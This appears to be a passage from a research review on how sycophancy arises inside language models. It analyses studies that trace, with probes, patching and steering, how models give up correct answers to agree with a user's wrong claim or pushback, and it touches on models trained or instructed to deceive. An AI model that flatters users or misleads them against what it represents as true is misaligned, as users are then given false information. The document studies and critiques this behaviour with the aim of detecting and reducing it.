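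The test questions and wordings should be new to the probe. In a side experiment, Jayabahu trained probes to detect an instruction to deceive, and checked whether their scores tracked the model's compliance with it. At the final layer the AUROC was 0.736 when test and training examples came from the same games, and 0.365 when both the games and the wordings were new. (The second test also had less training data, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.)

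When a researcher tries every layer and reports the best score, chance is higher than 0.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With shuffled labels, the average score was 0.588, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real truth direction scored 0.938, well above both, but a score of 0.62 would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Researchers need to check a model's behaviour before they interpret a probe. Two models gave every rival the same value, and they would have seemed to lie only some of the time if Jayabahu hadn't split their answers by the true bit. Similarly, a model that says "yes" to every user who sounds sure would look sycophantic on half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Models being compared should also tailor their answers about equally often. In Llama-3.1-8B, reward training at first seemed to hide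 the truth far more than an instruction did, because ally-trained probes scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. But the instructed model misled only 73.5% of rivals. In other model families, where Jayabahu could match the two kinds of model for behaviour, the probes scored 0.000 on both.

Lu's result is a reason to also ask the model afterwards, in a separate turn, whether it believes the answer it gave. If the model says it believes "Sydney", a probe that also scores "Sydney" as true may be tracking that endorsement. Researchers should therefore report the probe's scores separately for endorsed and rejected answers, at every layer, for both a frozen probe and a refitted one.

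Joswin and colleagues could apply most of this to their medical prompts by adding prompts in which the physician names the correct answer, then training a probe for the correct letter on prompts with hints. If that probe succeeded where their original one failed, the model had still represented the correct answer.

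## At which layers does the answer shift from the truth to the user's view?

When a model tells the geography teacher that Australia's capital is Sydney, Canberra may have been represented at the last-token position until Sydney displaced it in later layers, or it may never have been represented there. In the second case, the network could still represent Canberra elsewhere, such as at the question's tokens, without moving that information to the position that produces the reply.

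For multiple-choice questions, most of the evidence now favours the second possibility, although papers on sycophancy often use the word "override", which suggests the first. Models have different numbers of layers, so depth is easier to compare as a percentage, with layer 16 of 32 at 50%.

### Correct answers that late layers spoil

The first hypothesis goes back to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied imitation, not sycophancy. A model saw a series of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then had to label a new one. In the misleading version, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so negative reviews were always marked "positive" and positive ones "negative". With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct labels.

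They then applied the logit lens at every layer, in 11 models and on 14 datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. At what they call a critical layer, the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with wrong examples began to fall. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B it happened between layers 13 and 17 of 32, or 41% to 53% of the way through.

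Halawi and colleagues removed GPT-J's late layers to test whether those layers lower accuracy on misleading prompts. Without the layers after 16, average accuracy on misleading prompts rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy on correct prompts fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing only the attention heads from those layers worked as well as removing the whole layers, and removing only the MLPs did almost nothing. The researchers traced part of the effect to five heads that find earlier examples similar to the new one and copy their labels. Removing those five heads shrank the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by an average of 38.9%.

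Removing late layers helped much less in the other two models with reported averages, adding under 3 points in GPT2-XL and under 1 in GPT-NeoX. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so late layers can lower accuracy even without false information in the prompt.

Another of their results is more relevant to sycophancy. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, the intermediate layers no longer beat chance on misleading prompts. A middle layer can favour a word like "positive" as soon as the network has processed the review, but favouring "B" also requires working out what B stands for in that prompt. Nearly all the layer-by-layer experiments on sycophancy use letters as answers, so they may miss a correct answer that forms early.

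### A preference that never forms

Wang and colleagues followed the answer through Llama-3.1-8B using multiple-choice questions, with the user's wrong opinion placed before the question. At each layer they used the logit lens to get a logit for each of the four letters, and rescaled it:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

They call this the Decision Score. Here l_x is the logit of option x, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four options' logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 3, 5, 1 and 2, then B scores 1, A scores 0.5, D scores 0.25 and C scores 0.

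In layers 1 to 10, the correct answer and the user's answer had similar scores whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Between layers 16 and 19 (50% to 59% of the model's depth), the correct answer began to score higher under the plain prompt, while the user's answer began to score higher when the prompt included the opinion. Wang and colleagues place the turning point at about layer 19.

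*When Truth Is Overridden* also reports that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This differs from GPT-J, where a better answer was available in the middle layers and got worse in later ones. It also fits badly with the paper's title. "Override" can still be defended if it means that the opinion prevailed over knowledge stored in the network's weights, but it doesn't describe a change of answer between one layer and the next.

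The Decision Score is a poor measure of how strongly a model prefers an option, because one option always scores almost exactly 1 and another always scores 0, however close the logits are. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same scores as logits of 0, 10, 20 and 30. A high average therefore shows that an option often ranks near the top, but the model may favour it only slightly. Averages can also hide a brief lead for the correct answer if that lead comes at different layers for different questions.

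### A patch in the last layer

Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as emerging in two stages, a shift in preference at around layer 19 and then a deeper change in the model's representations. For evidence of the second stage, they applied the logit lens to the plain run and the opinion run and used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting probability distributions differed at each layer. The divergence stayed close to zero until the last part of the network and then rose steeply.

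This can be explained without a second stage, because both measures come from the same logit-lens readout and KL divergence depends on the answer letters' total probability. Suppose that at layer 19 the letters A and B share 1% of the probability, split 80 to 20 in the plain run and 20 to 80 in the opinion run, and every other token has the same probability in both runs. The divergence is about 0.008. If A and B share all the probability in the last layer, with the same split in each run, the divergence is about 0.83, a hundred times larger, even though neither run's preference between A and B has changed.

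The paper is also inconsistent about where the divergence peaks. For Llama, the peak is at around layer 23 in the section that introduces the measure, but at layer 32 in the section on patching and in a later comparison of first-person and third-person opinions. The researchers used layer 32 for their intervention.

Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so this patch copies the finished answer from one run into the other. The Qwen2.5-7B patch, at layer 27 of 28, is open to nearly the same objection.

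These results look like what we would see if patching simply copied the answer from one run into the other. Inserting activations from the opinion run into the plain run raised Llama's agreement with the user to 47%. Without patching, Llama had agreed with 46% to 49% of first-person opinions from self-described experts and beginners. Inserting plain-run activations into the opinion run lowered agreement by 36%, which would leave about 11% if these are percentage points. A model that answers two thirds of the questions correctly would agree with the user 11% of the time through ordinary mistakes, because a third of its errors would match the user's randomly chosen wrong letter.

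The figure caption appears to contradict the text about the effect of each patch. In the caption, the patch that induces sycophancy is labelled "Plain → Opinion-only", but according to the text, inserting plain activations into the opinion run reduced sycophancy. The appendix matches the text, and the text must be right, because an activation from the plain run contains no information about which letter the user prefers. The caption's arrows probably show how the behaviour changed, not where the activations came from.

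So the patching can't establish where the opinion takes effect. A useful test has to intervene before the answer appears.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* is that test. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, each in three versions. In their example, the correct answer is helium, option D. The plain version has only the question and its options. The opinion version adds a sentence in which the user says they believe the answer is B, hydrogen. The label-swapped version has no opinion, but swaps the letters of those two options and leaves their text in place, so helium is now B.

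The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but B is wrong in the run with the opinion and correct in the run with the swapped labels. Anything the two changes share is therefore part of picking a letter, whereas anything found only with the opinion has to do with the user.

To screen out lucky guesses, Chen and colleagues required the model to answer the plain question correctly, then keep choosing the correct text through three swaps of the option letters and three swaps of the option text. A model guessing independently each time would pass all seven checks about once in 256 questions. Among the questions that passed, a wrong opinion could change Llama's answer on 32.8%. Chen and colleagues tried all three wrong options and counted the question if any of them changed the answer, which gives a higher rate than trying only one.

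The logit lens results were much the same as before. In Llama, the probability of each of the four letters stayed near 25% through layer 16. From layer 17, 53% of the way through the model, the probability rose sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the opinion run.

But the logit lens misses anything that isn't yet in the output layer's format. (*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) trained tuned lenses for three model families instead, to follow the preference for an answer through written reasoning.) So Chen and colleagues also patched the last-token activation from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back:

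recovery(ℓ) = (Δ_patched(ℓ) − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the logit of the letter the model chose in the plain run minus the logit of the letter the user prefers. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run. If patching layer 14 raises Δ in the opinion run to 1, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change Δ, and 1 means it restored Δ to its plain-run value. They repeated the procedure with the label-swapped run in place of the opinion run.

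With swapped labels, recovery in Llama stayed close to zero through layer 16, with no prompt reaching 50%, then jumped at layer 17. With the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, 38% of the way through the model. So something about the opinion had reached the last-token position about five layers before any answer letter did. Mistral and Gemma showed the same order.

This is good evidence for the second hypothesis. In layers 12 to 16, the last-token position already carries the user's influence but not the letter of the correct answer, so there is no correct letter there for that influence to override.

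However, helium is the correct answer in both the plain run and the label-swapped run. If the last-token position at layer 14 represented helium without a letter attached, copying that representation into the label-swapped run would change nothing, because that run would already have the same one. The experiment therefore shows that the correct letter is absent from those layers, but not whether the content of the correct answer is absent too.

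### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time in Llama, again at the last-token position. In layers 0 to 16, some heads, which they call opinion heads, had a strong effect only in the opinion run. The correlation between head effects in the opinion run and the swapped-label run was 0.26 in these layers. In layers 17 to 31, it was 0.85, and largely the same heads mattered in both runs. They call these later heads answer retrieval heads.

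Probes on the heads' outputs supported the division. The opinion heads strongly encoded the letter the user had named, but not the correct letter, in either run. The retrieval heads encoded the correct letter in the plain run and the user's letter in the opinion run. The late heads therefore represent whichever answer the model is about to output, so they are a poor place to look for the correct answer when the model is about to give the user's.

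Very few heads account for most of the effect in Llama. Chen and colleagues took questions where the model had always given in and replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run. The sycophancy rate fell from 100% to 13.5%. The influence is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing ten heads left sycophancy rates of 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

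Switching off a head is a cruder intervention because it removes everything the head does, not just its response to the opinion. Still, setting a single opinion head in Llama to zero raised accuracy in the opinion run by as much as 44 points, and no single removal lowered accuracy in the plain run by more than 6 points. Removing a small set of these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy in the plain run.

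These heads do something more abstract than the label-copying heads in GPT-J. In one version, the user describes the answer without naming its letter or word, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same as when the user gave a plain letter. Eight of ten also recurred when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes out its answer instead of choosing from options. None of the ten fits the standard definition of an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

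Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied a retrieval head's output from one TriviaQA question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth as large an effect. We would expect this if the output means something like "the answer the user mentioned", which loses most of its meaning in another conversation. Since some effect remained, the output may also carry part of the answer itself.

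Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in the base version. The retrieval heads were equally strong in both versions, but the post-trained model's top opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Stronger opinion heads could make a model more sycophantic, but post-training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Tülu 3, a different assistant built on Llama 3.1's base model, became less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. The rate fell from 59.0% in the base model to 45.7% in the finished one. Either other post-training recipes affect these heads differently, or the strength of the opinion heads only partly determines the behaviour.

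### "Are you sure?"

A user can also push back without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by replying to the model's correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings fell to 0.27. Some heads that had worked slightly against the user's answer in the original setting now helped change the model's answer.

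Several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the pushback, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads work by suppressing it. If so, this is the only case in their experiments that gives the first hypothesis some support, because the correct answer reaches the last-token position and the network then suppresses it.

A simpler explanation is that the heads may encode the letter the model gave in its first answer, rather than the truth. That answer is in the transcript, and it was correct in every conversation kept for the analysis, so both kinds of head would look the same. Conversations in which the first answer was wrong would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence is also thinner than for stated opinions, since Gemma changed its answer under this kind of pressure on only 0.8% of questions, too few to analyse.

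*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also reports that different forms of social pressure, such as flattery and group agreement, act through different internal directions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that sycophancy and lying share certain heads. These may be yet another set, because the paper found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

### What the options still contain

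If the last-token position never held the correct letter, the retrieval heads must normally fetch it from somewhere. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) identify the source in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with a short argument for a wrong answer. There were nine such arguments per question, appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. Llama-3-8B switched to a wrong answer in 46.7% of the cases where it had answered correctly, despite a system prompt to put accuracy above agreement.

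The researchers replaced each component's output, one component at a time, with its output from a run without the argument. In Llama, restoring one attention head in layer 17 this way raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, while restoring the next best head raised it by 12. Restoring one head in Gemma-3-12B raised it by 66 points, and restoring two heads together in Qwen3-4B raised it by 80.

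Each decision head simply attends to the tokens of one option and copies that option's identity to the last-token position. In Llama, the argument mainly changed where the head attended. When Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention pattern from before the argument, so that it still read the current activations, they recovered 42 of the 47 points.

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed from the last-token position, with a key computed from each earlier position. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction in the options' activations accounts for most of the choice:

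attention score of option j ≈ (u_q · h_last) × c × (u_k · h_j)

Here h_last is the activation at the last-token position, h_j is the activation at option j, u_q and u_k are fixed directions, and c is a constant. Since c and u_q · h_last are the same for all the options, the ranking depends on u_k · h_j. Suppose c times u_q · h_last is 2, and u_k · h_j is 1.5 for the correct option and 0.5 for the wrong one. The scores are then 3 and 1, and the head attends mostly to the correct option. If the argument raises the wrong option's u_k · h_j to 2, its score becomes 4 and the head copies the wrong answer. When the researchers adjusted this feature directly, they could make Qwen choose the option they wanted about 90% of the time.

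Attention heads several layers earlier set the feature's value by moving information from the argument to the options' tokens. To locate these heads, Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in the argument with a vague phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". Copying the outputs of eight early heads from the vague version into the original closed 26% to 63% of the gap in the probability of the correct answer, depending on the model.

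Chen and colleagues found the user's influence at the last token, on the query side, while Sun and colleagues found it at the options, on the key side. The order of the prompt may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues place the argument before the options, so it can alter the activations at the options. In at least the two-turn and base-model versions of the prompts used by Chen and colleagues, the opinion comes after the options, so it can't affect the activations there and must act at later positions. Moving the same sentence from before the options to after them in a single model would test this.

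Either way, the correct answer can remain available at the options while the last-token position doesn't encode it. This is guaranteed when the opinion comes last. The patch on four opinion heads shows that the model could still use the options' activations. The patch changed only the last-token position, and those heads' outputs in the plain run didn't encode the correct letter. So when the patch restored the right answer, later heads must have read it from elsewhere in the prompt.

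The evidence is less conclusive when the argument comes first. Sun and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the tokens of the correct option from those of the option the argument supported, and reached 81% to 90% accuracy on new questions. But they left out the other two options, so a probe could do well just by detecting which option the argument supported.

Their repair of the decision heads is somewhat better evidence. They trained a small correction to the heads' keys, which raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy under persuasion from 48.8% to 90.1% on new questions. If the correction had only stopped the model from choosing the promoted option, and the model had then guessed among the other three, accuracy would have reached about 66%. The options' activations must therefore also have contained information about which of those three was correct. In the other three models, the correction recovered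 38% to 48% of the wrong answers, not far above the third expected from guessing.

### How the models compare

These are the depths at which an answer, right or wrong, first becomes visible at the last-token position, or at which the main decision heads are located. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which changes a figure by at most 2 or 3 points.

| Model | Study | Layer | Depth |
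|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 16–19 of 32 | 50–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joswin and colleagues | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Joswin and colleagues | 28 of 42 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Chen and colleagues | 28 of 42 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Joswin and colleagues | 29 of 36 | 81% |
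| Llama-3-8B | Sun and colleagues | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Sun and colleagues | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Sun and colleagues | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sun and colleagues | 24 of 36 | 67% |

In both models that the two teams share, the physician's hint in the medical study and the casual opinion in the work of Chen and colleagues took over at the same layer. The correct answer also took over at that layer in the label-swapped run, where nobody had expressed an opinion. The model therefore selects a letter at this layer whatever the reason, and calling it the layer where sycophancy occurs would be misleading. The user's influence starts earlier, at about 38% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

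One result doesn't fit neatly with the others. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, Joswin and colleagues' probes could apparently still read the correct letter at the last-token position in some layers before layer 28. Yet in the same model, Chen and colleagues could copy that position from any layer up to 27 without changing the answer letter. If both results hold, the correct letter was encoded there in a form that a probe could read but the rest of the network didn't use for the answer.

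The geography teacher's question has no list of options, so the model cannot hold "Canberra" at the tokens of an option. The TriviaQA results show that the same opinion heads are involved in questions like this, but not where the correct answer is held before the opinion reaches the last-token position. It could be at the question's tokens or already at the last-token position. The logit lens should be more informative here than it is with letters, since "Canberra" has a meaning of its own that a middle layer could favour. Applying it to TriviaQA questions on which the user changed the model's answer would test the first hypothesis more fairly than any multiple-choice experiment has.

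## Does the model register that the user is wrong, and does that signal affect the answer?

When a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the model may have processed the claim as it would a true one, or it may have represented the claim as false and agreed anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Manav Pandey calls the first account "blind agreement" and the second "registered-but-overridden". He argues for the second, based on experiments with twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

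A signal that the user's claim is wrong doesn't have to identify the correct answer. The network could represent "Sydney" as wrong while nothing at the last-token position indicates Canberra, so the second account is compatible with the evidence that the correct letter often never reaches that position. That account also claims both that the signal is present when the model gives in and that it affects the answer, and each claim needs its own evidence.

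### How Pandey ranked the heads

Pandey made two sets of prompts from TriviaQA. In the sycophancy set, the user states a wrong or a right answer and asks "Am I correct?" The other set includes no user opinion and asks the model to judge whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this task "lying", though the prompts don't ask the model to lie. The two sets use different questions, so a head can't rank high on both just by responding to particular names.

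For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last-token position depends on whether the claim is true:

importance = ‖W_O (v̄_false − v̄_true)‖

Here v̄_false and v̄_true are the head's average outputs for false and true claims, W_O is the matrix that writes those outputs into the residual stream, and the double bars mean a vector's length. If a head writes (3, 1) on average for false claims and (0, −3) for true ones, the difference is (3, 4) and the importance is 5.

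Pandey then compared about √N heads from the top of each ranking, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma with one that didn't involve correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15, so the shared heads aren't simply active in every task. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections between heads were also almost perfectly correlated across the tasks.

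The overlap looks weaker in at least one model when the ranking uses causal effects instead of output sizes. Pandey patched heads one at a time in three smaller models and compared the top 15 for each task. The lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is still more than chance.

### What happens when the heads are silent

Pandey next set the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model then agreed with 81% of wrong opinions, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

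This is good evidence that the heads influence the answer. The extra 53 points must come from claims the model used to reject, so the heads were helping it reject them. But the test provides no evidence about the original 28%, where the model agreed with the user while the heads were working normally.

Pandey picked these heads partly because they respond to falsehood in the true-or-false task, so it is also puzzling that the model does that task equally well without them. Either other components can compensate for their absence, or the model doesn't need these heads to judge truth.

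Silencing the heads might simply make the model more inclined to answer "yes". When Pandey translated the heads' shared direction into vocabulary, one end corresponded to words such as "none" and "neither", and the other to "yes" and "agreed". Removing the heads' output could shift the reply towards "yes" whatever the user claimed, and a true-or-false test might miss this because its answers use different words. Pandey also disabled all the attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and then restored two of the shared ones, which brought sycophancy to 58%, compared with 32% in the intact model. Restoring heads that only signalled error shouldn't make the model more sycophantic than it was when intact. A better test would measure how well the silenced model still distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong.

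The direction of the effect also varies between models. Here a positive number means silencing the shared heads pushed the model towards agreeing with the user's wrong claim. The control silences random heads with equally large output matrices.

| Model | Shared heads | Effect of silencing them (logits) | Control (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 32 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
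| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 34 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 of 32 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 of 40 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 72 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In Qwen3-8B, silencing the heads cut sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Pandey cites this model as a second case of preserved knowledge because its true-or-false accuracy was 50% before and after silencing. Each statement comes in a true and a false version, so 50% is chance. Before silencing, the model also agreed with 100% of wrong opinions. A model that answered "yes" and "true" to everything would get the same two scores, so the unchanged 50% can't show that any knowledge survived. Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%, is a better example of preserved knowledge.

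### Heads for truth or heads for sycophancy?

Chen and colleagues argue that the heads Pandey found probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey identified them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. Chen's group traced the user's stated opinion to a different set of early heads.

They are right that Pandey's "sycophancy" ranking never compares prompts where the model gave in with prompts where it resisted. But this is more of a problem for the name "sycophancy–lying circuit" than for the claim that the model registers the error, which only needs a truth signal that persists when the user states an opinion. If Pandey's heads carry that signal and Chen and colleagues' opinion heads carry the user's answer, that would also explain why silencing Chen's heads makes models less sycophantic while silencing Pandey's usually makes them more so. In that case,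 Pandey has found heads that help models resist, and the part of the network that overrides the truth signal is still unidentified.

Pandey's main argument that the heads carry more than a relabelled truth direction comes from opinions. Pandey contrasted agreeing with disagreeing on claims that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", and ranked the heads again. In all five models tested, many of the same heads ranked highest, but the direction they wrote was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14). By comparison, the top heads' directions for sycophancy and for false statements had an average cosine of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

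This result weakens the argument from overlapping heads. If the same heads can write unrelated directions for two tasks, their appearance in both rankings doesn't show that they carry the same signal. Evidence for that has to come from the cosines between the directions, which are less uniform than the overlaps. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines for individual top heads ranged from −0.27 to 0.80, so the directions for a user's false claim and a plain false statement were well aligned in some heads and slightly opposed in others.

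The factual and opinion directions may be at right angles because the factual contrast is between wrong and right users, whereas the opinion contrast is between agreeing and disagreeing. There is no reason why correctness and agreement should share a direction. Baez and colleagues compared giving in with holding firm for both facts and opinions, and found that the two directions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Silencing the heads common to all three of Pandey's tasks also had little effect on agreement with opinions, lowering it by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B and by a statistically insignificant 2 points in Gemma-2-2B, where the logits moved the other way.

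### Is the signal there when the model gives in?

Pandey's averages include every prompt with a wrong opinion, whether or not the model agreed. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of those opinions, so its average "this is wrong" signal could come mostly from those prompts. The "registered-but-overridden" claim applies only to the remaining 28%.

The same issue affects Pandey's disagreement with Ying and colleagues, whose plain-fact probes hardly transferred to sycophantic answers. Pandey trained probes to distinguish wrong from right opinions and tested them on plain true and false statements. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey explains the difference from Ying and colleagues' result by arguing that probes trained on the whole residual stream also learn task-specific features, while a direction found by subtracting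 averages retains only what the tasks share. But Pandey describes the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 as logistic regressions trained on the residual stream, which should transfer poorly if this explanation is right.

The choice of cases is a more likely explanation. Ying and colleagues kept only the wrong opinions that the model had accepted. If the error signal is strong when a model disagrees with the user and weak when it agrees, Pandey's probes would transfer well and Ying's would not, and the first account would be more accurate for sycophantic answers. The two teams used different answer formats and measured different tokens, which could also explain the difference.

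Qwen3-8B could provide the missing evidence. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, so nearly all of its wrong-opinion prompts should be cases where it gave in, yet its probe reached 0.85. Taken at face value, this supports the second account better than anything Pandey shows in Gemma. But Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so a test that reads a single token may record a "yes" that the finished reply would not contain.

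Pandey also used the logit lens to look for the moment of override. At each layer, Pandey computed the log-odds of one reply over its opposite, averaged them separately for prompts where the model resisted and prompts where it gave in, and subtracted the second average from the first. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap peaked at 20.12 in layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.87, an excess of

(20.12 − 8.87) / 8.87 ≈ 127%

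In Mistral-7B the excess was 89%, although the gap peaked at layer 30 of 32, near the end of the network rather than the middle. In Llama-3.1-70B the excess was 0%, because the gap kept growing to the last layer. Pandey infers that small models detect the error and then override that signal at a distinct point, while large models spread the override across many components.

An early peak in the gap is not clear evidence of an override, however, because Pandey's description allows two readings of the log-odds. If they always compare "no" with "yes", an early peak would count against an override. A network that registered the error on every prompt and gave in on some only later would make the two groups look alike in the middle layers and separate towards the end. If the log-odds instead compare the model's final reply with its opposite, an early peak could mean that the middle layers favoured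 the opposite of the reply the model went on to give. The curve for the sycophantic prompts alone would settle the matter, since an override requires the log-odds to favour "no" at some layer and "yes" at the end. The comparison also can't show whether the decline from 127% to 0% is due to size, because the three models each come from a different family.

### The signal after anti-sycophancy training

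Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. On Pandey's prompts, sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The two head rankings still shared 51 of their top 72 heads in the newer model, compared with 57 in the older one.

To see whether the signal still mattered, Pandey removed from the residual stream the direction d that separates wrong from right opinions:

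h′ = h − (h · d) d, where d has length 1

Sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. The models' different starting rates don't explain the difference, because the odds of agreeing rose about 1.5-fold in the older model and 12-fold in the newer one.

Pandey interprets the results to mean that post-training masks the circuit without removing it. But a model has to detect a false claim in order to reject it, so successful training against sycophancy should leave the error signal in place. The larger effect in Llama-3.3 suggests that the new post-training made the answer depend more on that signal. It probably changed something else too, because even with the direction removed, the newer model agreed with only about 30% of wrong opinions, fewer than the unmodified older model did.

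Meta's update changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a controlled version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The user was right in half of the 1,000 pairs, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC for transfer from opinions to plain statements fell only slightly, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed it even less.

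This supports persistence under light training. Pandey trained small adjustments to two of the matrices in each attention layer and left all the original weights unchanged, so heavier training might have a different effect. Persistence also isn't specific to training that reduces sycophancy. Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the model Pandey compared it with, but the correlation between its two head rankings was almost the same (0.848, against 0.846). The similarity of the rankings is evidently a poor guide to how often a model gives in.

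### Steering the heads that respond to doubt

Genadi and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish giving in from holding firm, a comparison missing from Pandey's rankings. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed 21% of all its answers from correct to incorrect and 11% from incorrect to correct.

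They trained probes to separate the two kinds of dialogue. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate and probes on MLP outputs up to 97.3%. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. They then steered each type of component by adding its probe's direction with a negative sign. These are the percentages of initially correct answers that the models reversed:

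| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in the MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The result for Llama is convincing, although steering along a random direction produced about a third of the reduction. The result for Gemma is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma would have reversed 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. Results on other datasets were mixed. Gemma's reversals fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, slightly more than on TruthfulQA, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Steering reduced Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU,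 no better than the system prompt did.

Although the MLP probes were highly accurate, steering with them was about as effective as adding a random direction.

The heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise the apology, a problem Baez and colleagues also found in their control experiment. But steering can change the model's answer, not just its politeness. In one example, the steered Gemma still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologised, but then repeated its correct answer that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus.

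Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions with the "truthful" directions from an earlier steering method. About a third of the top 32 attention heads were the same, and the average cosine was −0.22. Sycophantic replies here are false, so a small shared component would produce a weak negative value. Steering towards truth made both the first and the second answers more accurate but left the reversal rate unchanged, which suggests that a stronger truth signal is not enough to prevent sycophancy.

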